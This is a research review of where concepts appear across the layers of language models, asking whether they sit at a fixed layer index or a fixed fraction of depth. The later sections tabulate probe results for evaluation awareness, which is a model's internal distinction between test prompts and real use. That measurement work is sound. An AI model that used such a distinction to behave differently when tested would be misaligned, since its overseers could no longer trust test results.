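A model needs a minimum depth to fit all the steps. In the synthetic grammars of Doshi and colleagues, this minimum rises with the number of levels in the grammar, because the best algorithm takes 2n − 1 steps for n levels, or seven steps for their four-level grammars.

Doshi and colleagues also checked whether the layers of a trained transformer contain these steps. They built a theoretical network with exactly one layer per step, then used the residual stream of an eight-layer transformer to predict the contents of each layer in the theoretical network. Each step was easiest to predict from roughly the layer where it was expected. If seven steps stretch evenly across a model's layers, the fourth ends between layers 4 and 5 in an eight-layer model and just after layer 9 in a 16-layer one.

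*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a case in which extra layers do seem to add something new. A small transformer for tabular data was trained in the same way with three, four or five layers. Its effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions over which the activations spread, doubled and stayed there in the three- and four-layer versions. In the five-layer version it doubled and then returned to its initial value, so only the deepest network had a compression phase after the expansion.

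Compositional assembly predicts this kind of pattern, in which the first phase is present at every depth and a new phase follows when there are enough layers. But the networks have only three to five layers, which may be near the minimum depth for the task. They are also too shallow to show whether the first phase keeps its layer number. Under proportional stretching, a step at layer 1 of 3 would move to between layers 1 and 2 of 5, which is hard to distinguish from staying at layer 1. We can't infer from this result what happens between 32 and 80 layers.

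How layers are connected also matters. *DepthBench* (2026) compares deep, narrow transformers with shallow, wide ones that have similar parameter counts and the same training budget. Pre-LN designs, which normalise the stream before each attention or MLP unit and then add the unit's output, gained little from extra depth and sometimes did worse. Two designs with more flexible connections between layers, hyper-connections and full attention residuals, gained consistently. Their layers also differed more from each other, and the order of the layers mattered more.

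Csordás and colleagues analysed only Pre-LN transformers, so their finding may describe only how that design uses depth. In a transformer with hyper-connections, new layers might more often add new steps, and a concept's layer number might be more stable. That would support the hypothesis in some models, but it would also be evidence against a single layer number that holds for every transformer.

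### Do harder inputs use more layers?

We can also keep the model fixed and vary the problem. If concepts need a certain number of sequential steps, a problem with more steps should need later layers. A transformer runs all its layers on every token, so we have to measure which layers contribute to the answer.

Csordás and colleagues measured this with a depth score. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens and recorded how much that changed the computation at later tokens. If e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l, the score is the average layer index weighted by effect:

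d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score rises when late layers matter more. It stayed flat as problems got harder in MATH, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty levels. It also stayed flat in MQuAKE as questions required more hops from one fact to another. The sample was small, with 20 examples for each difficulty level or number of hops.

Hu and colleagues also found that effective depth did not increase for harder tasks, and that models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than their base models. They suggest that these models reason better because they write more text, not because they process each token more deeply.

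In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion. They used the tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first applies a trained correction to each layer's vector. For each word the model finally predicted, they recorded the first layer at which it was the top prediction. On average, this was around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, and about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

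In two unrelated models, simple words appear at layer 5 and complex ones at layer 20. Both models have 32 layers, so this agreement fits the fixed-complexity hypothesis and a fixed proportion of depth equally well.

It is also doubtful that "the" appears early because the model has finished processing it. A word's frequency may explain its layer better than its complexity does. Gupta and colleagues themselves show that early layers mostly predict common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third of the final ones, and later layers changed roughly 80% of those early predictions. If the right answer is "the", the default prediction is correct before the model has done much processing.

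Their results on facts are less vulnerable to this problem. When an answer was three tokens long, such as "New York City", Pythia-6.9B reached the first token at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The model has to find the fact to produce the first token, and the later tokens are easier once the first is in the text. The onset layer for the same fact therefore depends on how much of the answer the model has already written.

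Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, varied difficulty more carefully. Their prompts are short family stories. In one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to give Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, which is "daughter". This story has two hops, and the longest in the main test have ten. The answer is always a single token, so the model can't work through the steps in writing.

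In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at the same layer for every number of hops. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones. Curth and colleagues think the earlier studies missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. This objection is reasonable, because a few extra layers of computation on one decisive token would hardly show in an average over a whole solution.

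But some steps happened at earlier layers in longer stories. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and used activation patching to follow the changed information. In longer stories, this information began moving from the changed word to other tokens at earlier layers. When the stories were mostly about brothers and sisters, it also reached the final token earlier on average, but not when the relations were more varied. The models used more layers for longer chains partly by starting sooner. So the layer at which a model passes on "brother" can depend on how many other relations are in the story.

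Words for family relations became likely predictions roughly two-thirds of the way through all the models. The GPT-2 models in the study have between 12 and 48 layers, so that would be layer 8 in the smallest and layer 32 in the largest. The exact proportion differed between model families, with Phi-4 earliest and Qwen2.5 latest, but was consistent within most of them. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed layer number. But it only covers the point where a relation is ready for output, and a probe might find the same relation much earlier.

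### Training changes how a model uses its depth

The flat depth scores don't rule out transformers using later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on DeepMind Math, a set of generated math problems. They erased the stream at one token and layer at a time to see up to which layer the model still needed the information there. In all of these models, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was clearer in a design that shares weights between layers, and clearer still when the models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. These results come from four examples. When Csordás and colleagues instead fine-tuned an existing Llama model, most examples showed no such change.

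Curth and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories using either LoRA, which trains only small additions to the attention weights, or full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Both methods taught the models the task. With LoRA, the answers appeared at about the same depth as in the original model, whatever the number of hops. With full fine-tuning, the answers to longer stories appeared later, especially in the larger models.

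Full fine-tuning also made family relations readable with the logit lens at a much earlier layer than in the original model. The architecture, the number of layers and the amount of processing the concept requires stayed the same, so training alone caused the shift.

In the process, the fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to predict text. Curth and colleagues suggest that ordinary models have to use their early layers for tasks such as assembling words from tokens, which leaves fewer layers for a particular problem. This might make some concepts first appear at a similar layer in all general-purpose language models. The cause would be their shared training objective, so the same concept could appear at a different layer in a model trained for something else.

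The shift may also have occurred because full fine-tuning put the information into a form that the logit lens can read earlier, without changing when the model works out the relation. Separate probes trained on each version of the model could distinguish between these explanations.

### What a low effective depth means

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that one natural way to measure a model's "effective depth" gives a very low number however different its layers are. Researchers often describe deep models as having a small effective depth, but a low number on this measure doesn't prove that most layers do nothing new.

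Their measure starts from the similarity between the stream at different layers. If all layers have the same representation the effective depth is 1, and if their representations are unrelated it is L. The formula is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1.

Now suppose that every layer adds something completely unrelated to what the other layers add. The stream at layer 20 is the sum of 20 updates, and at layer 21 it is the sum of the same 20 and one more. On their measure, the similarity between layer l and a later layer m is l/m, which is 0.95 for layers 20 and 21. Putting these similarities into the formula gives

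D = 2L / (L + 1)

This is always below 2. A 32-layer model scores 1.94 and an 80-layer model 1.98, even though no layer repeats another's work.

Gahtan and colleagues found that fifteen of sixteen language models scored below even this reference value, mainly because each model's updates resemble one another. This fits the idea that neighbouring layers do related work, but it doesn't show that those layers are unnecessary. Networks with random weights had similar scores. Training changed the score, measured as a fraction of the number of layers, by at most 0.018, so most of the low value comes from the way residual streams add up.

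This warning applies to measures that compare the accumulated stream, not to every result about effective depth. Csordás and colleagues compute their depth score by skipping layers, and their linear maps compare two trained models. But we can't tell from high similarity between layers 20 and 21 alone whether layer 21 added a new step.

### Coordination between layers

For one layer to build on another, its output has to depend on what the other layer wrote. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds to a stream h. The effect of layer i on a later layer j is

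δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

δ is the difference between layer j's output when layer i runs and its output when layer i is skipped. If δ is zero, the two layers work independently. Kim and Lim divide the size of δ by the size of layer j's actual output. They extend the method to groups of up to six adjacent layers by subtracting everything that smaller groups explain, which leaves only the part that needs all of the layers together.

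They followed seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families through training. The dependence grew in all 35 combinations of model and group size, with groups ranging from two to six. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six.

Kim and Lim also found that, in all 35 combinations, removing the joint component from the stream did more damage than removing a random vector of the same size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint component multiplied perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 809, while removing the random vector doubled it. The margins were much smaller in Amber-7B. For groups of four, removing the joint component multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector.

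These results are hard to explain if the model is a pure ensemble, in which layers do the same job separately and the model averages their answers. Groups of layers with different jobs would explain them better. But layers can depend on each other without each one adding a new step. For example, a layer depends on the previous one if it corrects a small error the previous layer left or continues its calculation in smaller steps.

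If deeper models do take smaller steps, each layer should have less effect on the next. Kim and Lim's figures for pairs of adjacent layers allow a rough check:

| Model | Layers | Dependence at the first checkpoint | Dependence at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
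| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The last column falls with depth, as we would expect if deeper models took smaller steps, and width doesn't seem to be the reason, since Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are equally wide. But the first column falls in the same way, when the models have learned little or nothing, so the pattern may come mostly from the architecture. The pattern also doesn't hold for groups of six, where Pythia-6.9B has the highest final value of all seven models.

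Kim and Lim measured only adjacent layers. A concept could depend on one layer near the input and another twenty layers later, and their method would miss it.

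## Do layers of different models match by number or by proportion?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* uses linear maps to compare the layers of two models from one family. To test whether the pattern is general, researchers need a method that also works for models from different companies, whose vectors have different lengths.

### Comparing layers by their nearest neighbours

Two models can store the same information along completely different directions, so we can't compare their vectors number by number. But we can compare which texts end up close together. Take n texts, run them through both models, and save one vector per text from a chosen layer of each. Then list, for each text x, the k other texts with the closest vectors. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

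M = (1/kn) Σ |N₁(x) ∩ N₂(x)|

N₁(x) and N₂(x) are the sets of neighbours of x at the two layers, and the sum runs over all n texts. Here is an invented example with five texts and k = 2:

| Text | Neighbours in model 1 | Neighbours in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | 1 |
| B | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C | A, B | B, D | 1 |
| D | C, E | A, E | 1 |
| E | C, D | C, D | 2 |

The layers share 7 of 10 neighbours, so their similarity is 0.7, but unrelated layers would score 0.5 here on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the average score for unrelated layers is k/(n − 1). With 2,048 texts and k = 10, that is only about 0.005.

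An affinity matrix collects these scores for every pair of layers, with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other. If each layer resembles only its counterpart, the high scores form a line. For models of 32 and 80 layers, the line would pass through these points:

| Layer in the 32-layer model | Fixed index | Fixed proportion | Same distance from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
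| 4 | 4 | 10 | 52 |
| 12 | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 68 |
| 32 | 32 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose a grid has a row for each layer of a 32-layer model and a column for each layer of an 80-layer model, and a line marks the layers that match. If layers match by number, the line moves one column per row and stops at column 32, so the deeper model's last 48 layers have no counterpart. If they match by proportion, the line moves 2.5 columns per row and runs from corner to corner. If they match by distance from the output, the deeper model's first 48 layers have no counterpart.

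### Twenty-four models and the same web texts

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares every pair of 24 open models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. One of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. The paper uses 2,048 texts from a collection of web pages, mostly news, takes each text's vector from its last token, and sets k = 10. In all 276 model pairs, layer pairs near the diagonal of the matrix were more similar than those away from it.

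Wolfram and Schein's main example is a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of the text's 10 nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share 6. Yet layers 10 and 30 of Llama share none. If the models matched only because some texts are obviously alike, the neighbours should be the same at every depth. Wolfram and Schein conclude that different models go through much the same sequence of representations, "stretched and squeezed" to fit their number of layers.

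In Wolfram and Schein's full matrix, the most similar layers of two models were at about the same relative depth, not at the same layer number. They report that no pair of models departed far from proportionality. The pairs in the example above fit distance from the output better. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so a fixed proportion would match Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13, and layer 30 with layer 39. The example matches them with layers 20 and 40, which leaves 22 layers in both models after the first pair and two after the second. But Wolfram and Schein chose these pairs as illustrations, and a layer can share many neighbours with several layers of another model, so the example doesn't establish an exact mapping.

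Their significance test can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish between the three lines. It compares the average similarity inside a band with the average outside it. For a model with n layers and a shallower one with m, the band contains layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one whenever

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

The band runs from the fixed-index line to the line for equal distance from the output, and the proportional line lies between them. For a 32-layer model and an 80-layer model, the band covers 61% of the matrix.

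The test is still good evidence that models share the order of their layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other anyway, so Wolfram and Schein cut each matrix into five-by-five blocks and reassembled random blocks 100,000 times. This keeps the local resemblance but destroys any long diagonal. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005.

The case for a fixed proportion therefore depends on which layers match best. Gröger and colleagues warn that picking the best of many layer pairs raises the similarity score even for unrelated models, especially deep ones. This bias matters less for the positions of the matches, since chance alone wouldn't line them up along a diagonal.

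### One-to-one early layers

The best evidence for a fixed index also comes from these matrices. When Wolfram and Schein compared Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, with Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80, the early layers matched almost one to one. The larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one, and the late layers were all so similar that the diagonal faded. They call this pattern typical and put the one-to-one range at the first 15 to 20 layers. They tentatively suggest that every model has to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model can compress.

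If this is right, a concept with its onset at layer 12 in Mistral-7B could also have its onset at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-70B, even though the relative depths are 0.375 and 0.15. Later concepts would have their onsets at different layers in the two models. If the first 20 layers match one to one, Mistral's other 12 layers would correspond to Llama's other 60, or five each, and a concept at layer 26 in Mistral would be at about layer 50 in Llama. The depth exponent would be 0 for the early concept and about 0.7 for the later one.

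However, one-to-one matching in the early layers is hard to reconcile with the claim that no pair of models departs far from proportionality. One-to-one matching would pair layer 15 of Mistral with layer 15 of Llama, while proportional matching would pair it with layer 37 or 38. Wolfram and Schein judged the one-to-one range by looking at the matrices, so its length is uncertain.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) may show a trace of the same effect. It compares the distances between all pairs of texts in five models, but only at equal relative depths. Agreement was above 0.9 at the embedding, as expected when the models receive the same words. It was lowest at 25% of depth and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer. Wolfram and Schein, who searched for the best match at any depth, found no such dip. The studies'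 different measures might explain this. Another possible explanation is that early layers match by number, so comparing them at equal relative depth pairs the wrong layers and lowers agreement.

The diagonal also depends on the input. Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with strings of 100 random characters, and the diagonal disappeared. The early and late layers of all the models grouped the strings by their last few characters, so these layers all resembled one another, but the middle layers differed between models. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the match between layers.

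### Learning the correspondence

Researchers can also train a network to find which layers correspond. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this for seven models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer of a target model, the network learns how much weight to give each layer of a source model when predicting the target's vectors.

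Much of the weight fell near the line of equal relative depth, but when the models had different numbers of layers, the pattern curved around the middle of the network. Each target layer also drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one made the predictions worse. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise reports that one layer of a shallow network often spreads over several neighbouring layers of a deeper one. So layer 12 of one model may have no single matching layer in another.

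Sudakov and colleagues also tried fixed rules. The table shows how often the predicted and actual vectors for the same text were nearest neighbours when they predicted smaller models from bigger ones:

| Rule for matching layers | Nearest to the prediction is the right text | Nearest to the actual vector is the right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from the output | 75.9% | 87.4% |
| Equal relative depth | 75.7% | 91.8% |
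| Learned map | 84.7% | 95.8% |

Matching layers by relative depth did better overall than matching them by distance from the output, though only on one of these two measures. The comparison doesn't include matching by layer number, which would have tested the fixed-index hypothesis directly. The learned map can change with the input, and it did better than versions restricted to one map for every text. A layer's counterpart may therefore depend on what the model is processing.

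The tendency also appears in vision models. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) reports that similarly placed layers of different vision models generally predict each other best. iGPT is an exception because its layers are so alike that a layer of another model predicts all of them equally well.

### Pythia and Mamba

Comparing models with different architectures is a harder test. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of similar size. Instead of attention, Mamba uses a running state, updated at every token, to carry information along the text. Both models have the same tokenizer and training data.

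Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points. A feature at layer l of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around layer 2l of Mamba's 24.

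This match fits a fixed index as well as a fixed proportion if we count sublayers instead of layers. A Pythia layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP, while a Mamba layer is a single block that does both jobs, which is why Mamba has twice as many layers. If we treat each Mamba block as one sublayer, both models have 24 sublayers, and layer l of Pythia ends at sublayer 2l. A fixed index and a fixed proportion then both predict the match that Wang and colleagues found. The match favors a fixed proportion only if we count layers, because a fixed index would then put it at layer l of Mamba.

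Counting sublayers also has a weakness. As Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. The MLP can't use attention's output from the same layer, so the two sublayers are not the sequential steps that the fixed-complexity hypothesis is about. If one Pythia layer and one Mamba block each count as one step, the match at layer 2l favours a fixed proportion rather than a fixed index. But nobody has shown that these steps are equal, so the result is at best weak evidence against a fixed index.

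The proportional match was also slightly less exact when Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features instead of Pythia's. Mamba's first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three, but under a fixed proportion only the first six would. The researchers attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of layers that mainly hold simple features. The features that matched most closely were mostly simple, such as those for a single word, punctuation mark or digit. More complex features, which are more like the concepts that interest safety researchers, were harder to match and typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

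Single neurons match much less well across models than these features do. Wang and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for "universal neurons" that respond to the same inputs in transformers trained from different random starting points. Only 1% to 5% of neurons qualified, and the matching neurons tended to be at nearby layers. But those models had the same architecture and number of layers, so the result can't distinguish matching by layer number from matching by relative depth. Between Pythia and Mamba, Wang and colleagues found almost no matching neurons.

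### Stages of inference

Before most of these comparisons, Lad and colleagues had proposed a coarser regularity. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. From these results and further measurements, they proposed that language models work in four stages:

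1. *Detokenization* combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering* builds up features from the context.
3. *Prediction ensembling* turns those features into candidates for the next token.
4. *Residual sharpening* removes features that are no longer needed and narrows down the candidates.

Lad and colleagues plotted several measurements against relative depth for GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models with 12 to 48 layers. Attention to the previous five tokens was strongest in the early layers. About halfway through, at layer 6 in the smallest GPT-2 model and layer 24 in the largest, the models began converting internal representations into predictions. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens became common near the end. These results support a proportional layout, but plotting against relative depth makes every model start and end at the same point,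 which guarantees some agreement. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may progress differently.

Later work has tested parts of this scheme. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses causal interventions and places detokenization mainly in the early layers of every architecture it covers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant here because it measures how the length of each stage changes with model depth. It finds three phases in eight models from the Qwen and OLMo families, which take up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

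The lengths of the phases don't support a fixed proportion, even though these averages seem to. The first and last phases took a nearly constant number of layers, and almost all the extra layers in deeper models went to the middle phase. The last phase didn't grow with depth in the Qwen models, and it grew by about one layer for every nine added in the OLMo models. This fits with Wolfram and Schein's matrices, in which early layers match one-to-one, and with Liu and colleagues' finding that the first and last layers behave alike across models of every depth.

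In such a model, a concept from the first phase would stay at the same layer number as depth increases, while one from the last phase would stay at the same distance from the output. A concept four layers before the end would be at layer 28 of 32 and layer 76 of 80. Its depth exponent is about 1.1, close to the 1 expected for a fixed proportion, so researchers studying late concepts could easily mistake a fixed distance from the output for a fixed proportion.

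How a model was built can matter more than its depth in determining where stages appear. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looks for the stages in models that run the same block of layers several times. One of them, Ouro 2.6B, has a 48-layer block, which its developers made by training a 24-layer model and then duplicating its layers. Each half of the block goes through the stages separately. Matching by proportion would have produced one pass spread over all 48 layers, while matching by layer number would have produced one pass followed by something new. Another looped model, Huginn-0125, shows no recognisable stages.

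### From whole layers to single concepts

Even if we knew exactly which layers matched, we couldn't infer where truthfulness or sarcasm first appears. A text's nearest neighbours depend on whatever affects its vector most. In the ice-climbing example, many of the neighbours at Llama's layer 10 end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and that ending may be the only reason the two models' neighbours overlap there. A concept with a small effect on the vector could appear five layers earlier without changing any of the neighbours.

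An overall similarity score can also hide disagreement about finer distinctions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models by how far apart each places the same pairs of sentences, mainly at the second-to-last layer. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts, but only about 0.10 among close neighbours, roughly the nearest 0.5% of texts. Wolfram and Schein found strong agreement at about the same scale, using ten neighbours out of 2,047. The two results are compatible if models agree on which texts are neighbours but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern between vision and language models.

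Wu and Khosla found a correlation of 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, compared with 0.48 for a mixed set.

The best layer for detecting a concept can be far from where the overall match between two models would place it. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, the best layer for telling tests from real use was near the end of Qwen 2.5 1.5B but near the start of the 14B model. The linear maps between these two models would have placed it around layer 46 of the 14B model's 48.

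## Does a single concept appear at the same place in every model?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for the correctness of an answer in several models and reported "layer universality" at roughly 65–70% of depth in *Correctness Is a Direction*. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, by Archit Manek, examines evaluation awareness in several models. Evaluation awareness is the difference inside a model between test prompts and prompts from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had already looked for it in one large model in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*.

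*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best layers for steering. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used activation patching to find where a model carries information about the language of a text.

The table gives the best layer in each model, as the researchers number it, and that number divided by the total number of layers.

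| Concept and method | Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, reading | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Answer correctness, reading | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Answer correctness, reading | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 |
| Answer correctness, reading | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 or 22 | 0.68 or 0.79 |
| Answer correctness, reading | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20 | 0.63 |
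| Evaluation awareness, probe | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 23 | 0.88 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | about 16 | 0.56 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 27 | 0.96 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 35 | 0.97 |
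| Evaluation awareness, probe | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 41 | 0.98 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Evaluation awareness, probe | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 23 | 0.29 |
| Seven behaviours, steering | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Seven behaviours, steering | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 |
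| Seven behaviours, steering | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Seven behaviours, steering | Mistral-7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal, steering | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 21, 14, 10, 20 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.36, 0.71 |
| Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal, steering | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16, 14, 20, 10 | 0.50, 0.44, 0.63, 0.31 |
| Sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity, refusal, steering | Mistral-7B | 32 | 15, 19, 21, 8 | 0.47, 0.59, 0.66, 0.25 |
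| Language of a text, patching | gemma-4-31B | 62 | 37 | 0.60 |
| Language of a text, patching | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 36–42 | 0.56–0.66 |

A difference of one or two layers between studies means little, because the researchers number layers differently. Raj counts from 0 and reads the stream after each layer, while Manek counts from 1 and reads it before each layer. "Layer 13" therefore refers to the stream after fourteen layers in Raj's work and after twelve in Manek's.

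### Whether an answer is correct

Armstrong and colleagues gave each model a multiple-choice science question followed by one of the possible answers, and recorded the stream at the last token. They computed the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They then used this direction to answer new questions, choosing the answer whose vector pointed furthest along it. The best layer was the one that gave the most right answers on separate validation questions.

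In all five models, the best layers were between 56% and 70% of the way through. But Armstrong and colleagues tested only fractions of depth from 0.60 to 0.90, rounded down to a whole layer, which gave layers 9 to 14 of 16, 15 to 23 of 26, 16 to 25 of 28, and 19 to 28 of 32.

The layers Armstrong and colleagues tested in the smallest model, which has 16 layers, don't overlap with those they tested in the other four, so their sweep could not have found one layer number for all five. Even if correctness were easiest to read at layer 12 in every model, they would have tested that layer only in the smallest one. The best layer they found in that model, layer 9, is also the shallowest they tested there, so the real peak may be earlier.

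The sweep gives some evidence against an earlier peak in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 53.0% at 0.60 of depth to 60.6% at 0.70, then fell back to 53.0% at 0.75. If the peak were at layer 12, accuracy should already have been falling between 0.60 and 0.70, unless the curve has two peaks. The Gemma-2-2B results are much less informative, because accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 67.8% from 0.60 to 0.80. With 500 test questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the best layer could be anywhere in that range. Flat curves like this are common. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found almost no difference between layers from 3/8 of depth upwards.

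A fixed index of 19 would work well for three of the deeper models. In the full sweep, layer 19 was the best in Gemma-2-2B and came within half a percentage point of the best result in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen2.5-7B could have added a fourth case, but its result is ambiguous because Armstrong and colleagues list the model with 32 layers. It has 28, as Raj reports. Their best result for it, 82.5%, is at a fraction of 0.70. If their software took the number of layers from the model, this was layer 19, at 0.68 of depth, and a fixed index of 19 would fit all four deeper models. If the software used 32, this was layer 22, at 0.79 of depth, which is outside the range they report. Layer 19 would then have scored only 62.8%, and a fixed index would fit badly.

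The paper also has smaller problems. The text gives layer 21 as the best in Llama-3.1-8B, while a table gives layer 20, which is what rounding down produces. In Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 did better than the chosen layer 9 (53.2% against 44.2%), but the result for layer 12 is probably an error. Choosing the answer with the *lowest* score at that layer was right 54.0% of the time, and because each question has one right answer, the two figures for layer 12 can't add up to more than 100% unless answers tie.

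### Whether a prompt comes from a test

Manek built probes from 203 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, both prompts contain the same question ("Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?"), but one has the answer A, for yes, and the other has B, for no. The probe direction at each layer is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer token. Manek used these directions to score 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from real use, averaging over all the tokens in each prompt.

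The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Qwen2.5 peaks move from near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models to the first two layers of the 14B and 32B models, with the 7B model in between. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with its peak at layer 8 of 24, doesn't follow this trend. Gemma 2 shows a similar shift, from layer 23 of 26 and layer 41 of 42 in the smaller models to layer 14 of 46 in the largest.

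Between the 1.5B and 14B Qwen models, the depth exponent is about −6, far from the values expected for either a fixed layer index or a fixed proportion of depth.

No rule based only on the number of layers could fit these results. Three of the eleven models have 28 layers, so a fixed index, a fixed proportion, a mixture of the two and a fixed distance from the output each predict the same layer for all three. But the peaks were at layer 12 in Llama-3.2-3B and, within the Qwen2.5 family, at about layer 16 in the 7B model and layer 27 in the 1.5B model.

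(Manek reports only relative depths. Multiplying them by the models' layer counts gives a whole number, allowing for rounding, except for Qwen2.5-7B. Its depth of 0.560 falls between layers 15 and 16 of 28. It would match layer 18 of 32, so Manek may have used the same wrong total as Armstrong and colleagues. Even layer 18 would be far from layers 12 and 27.)

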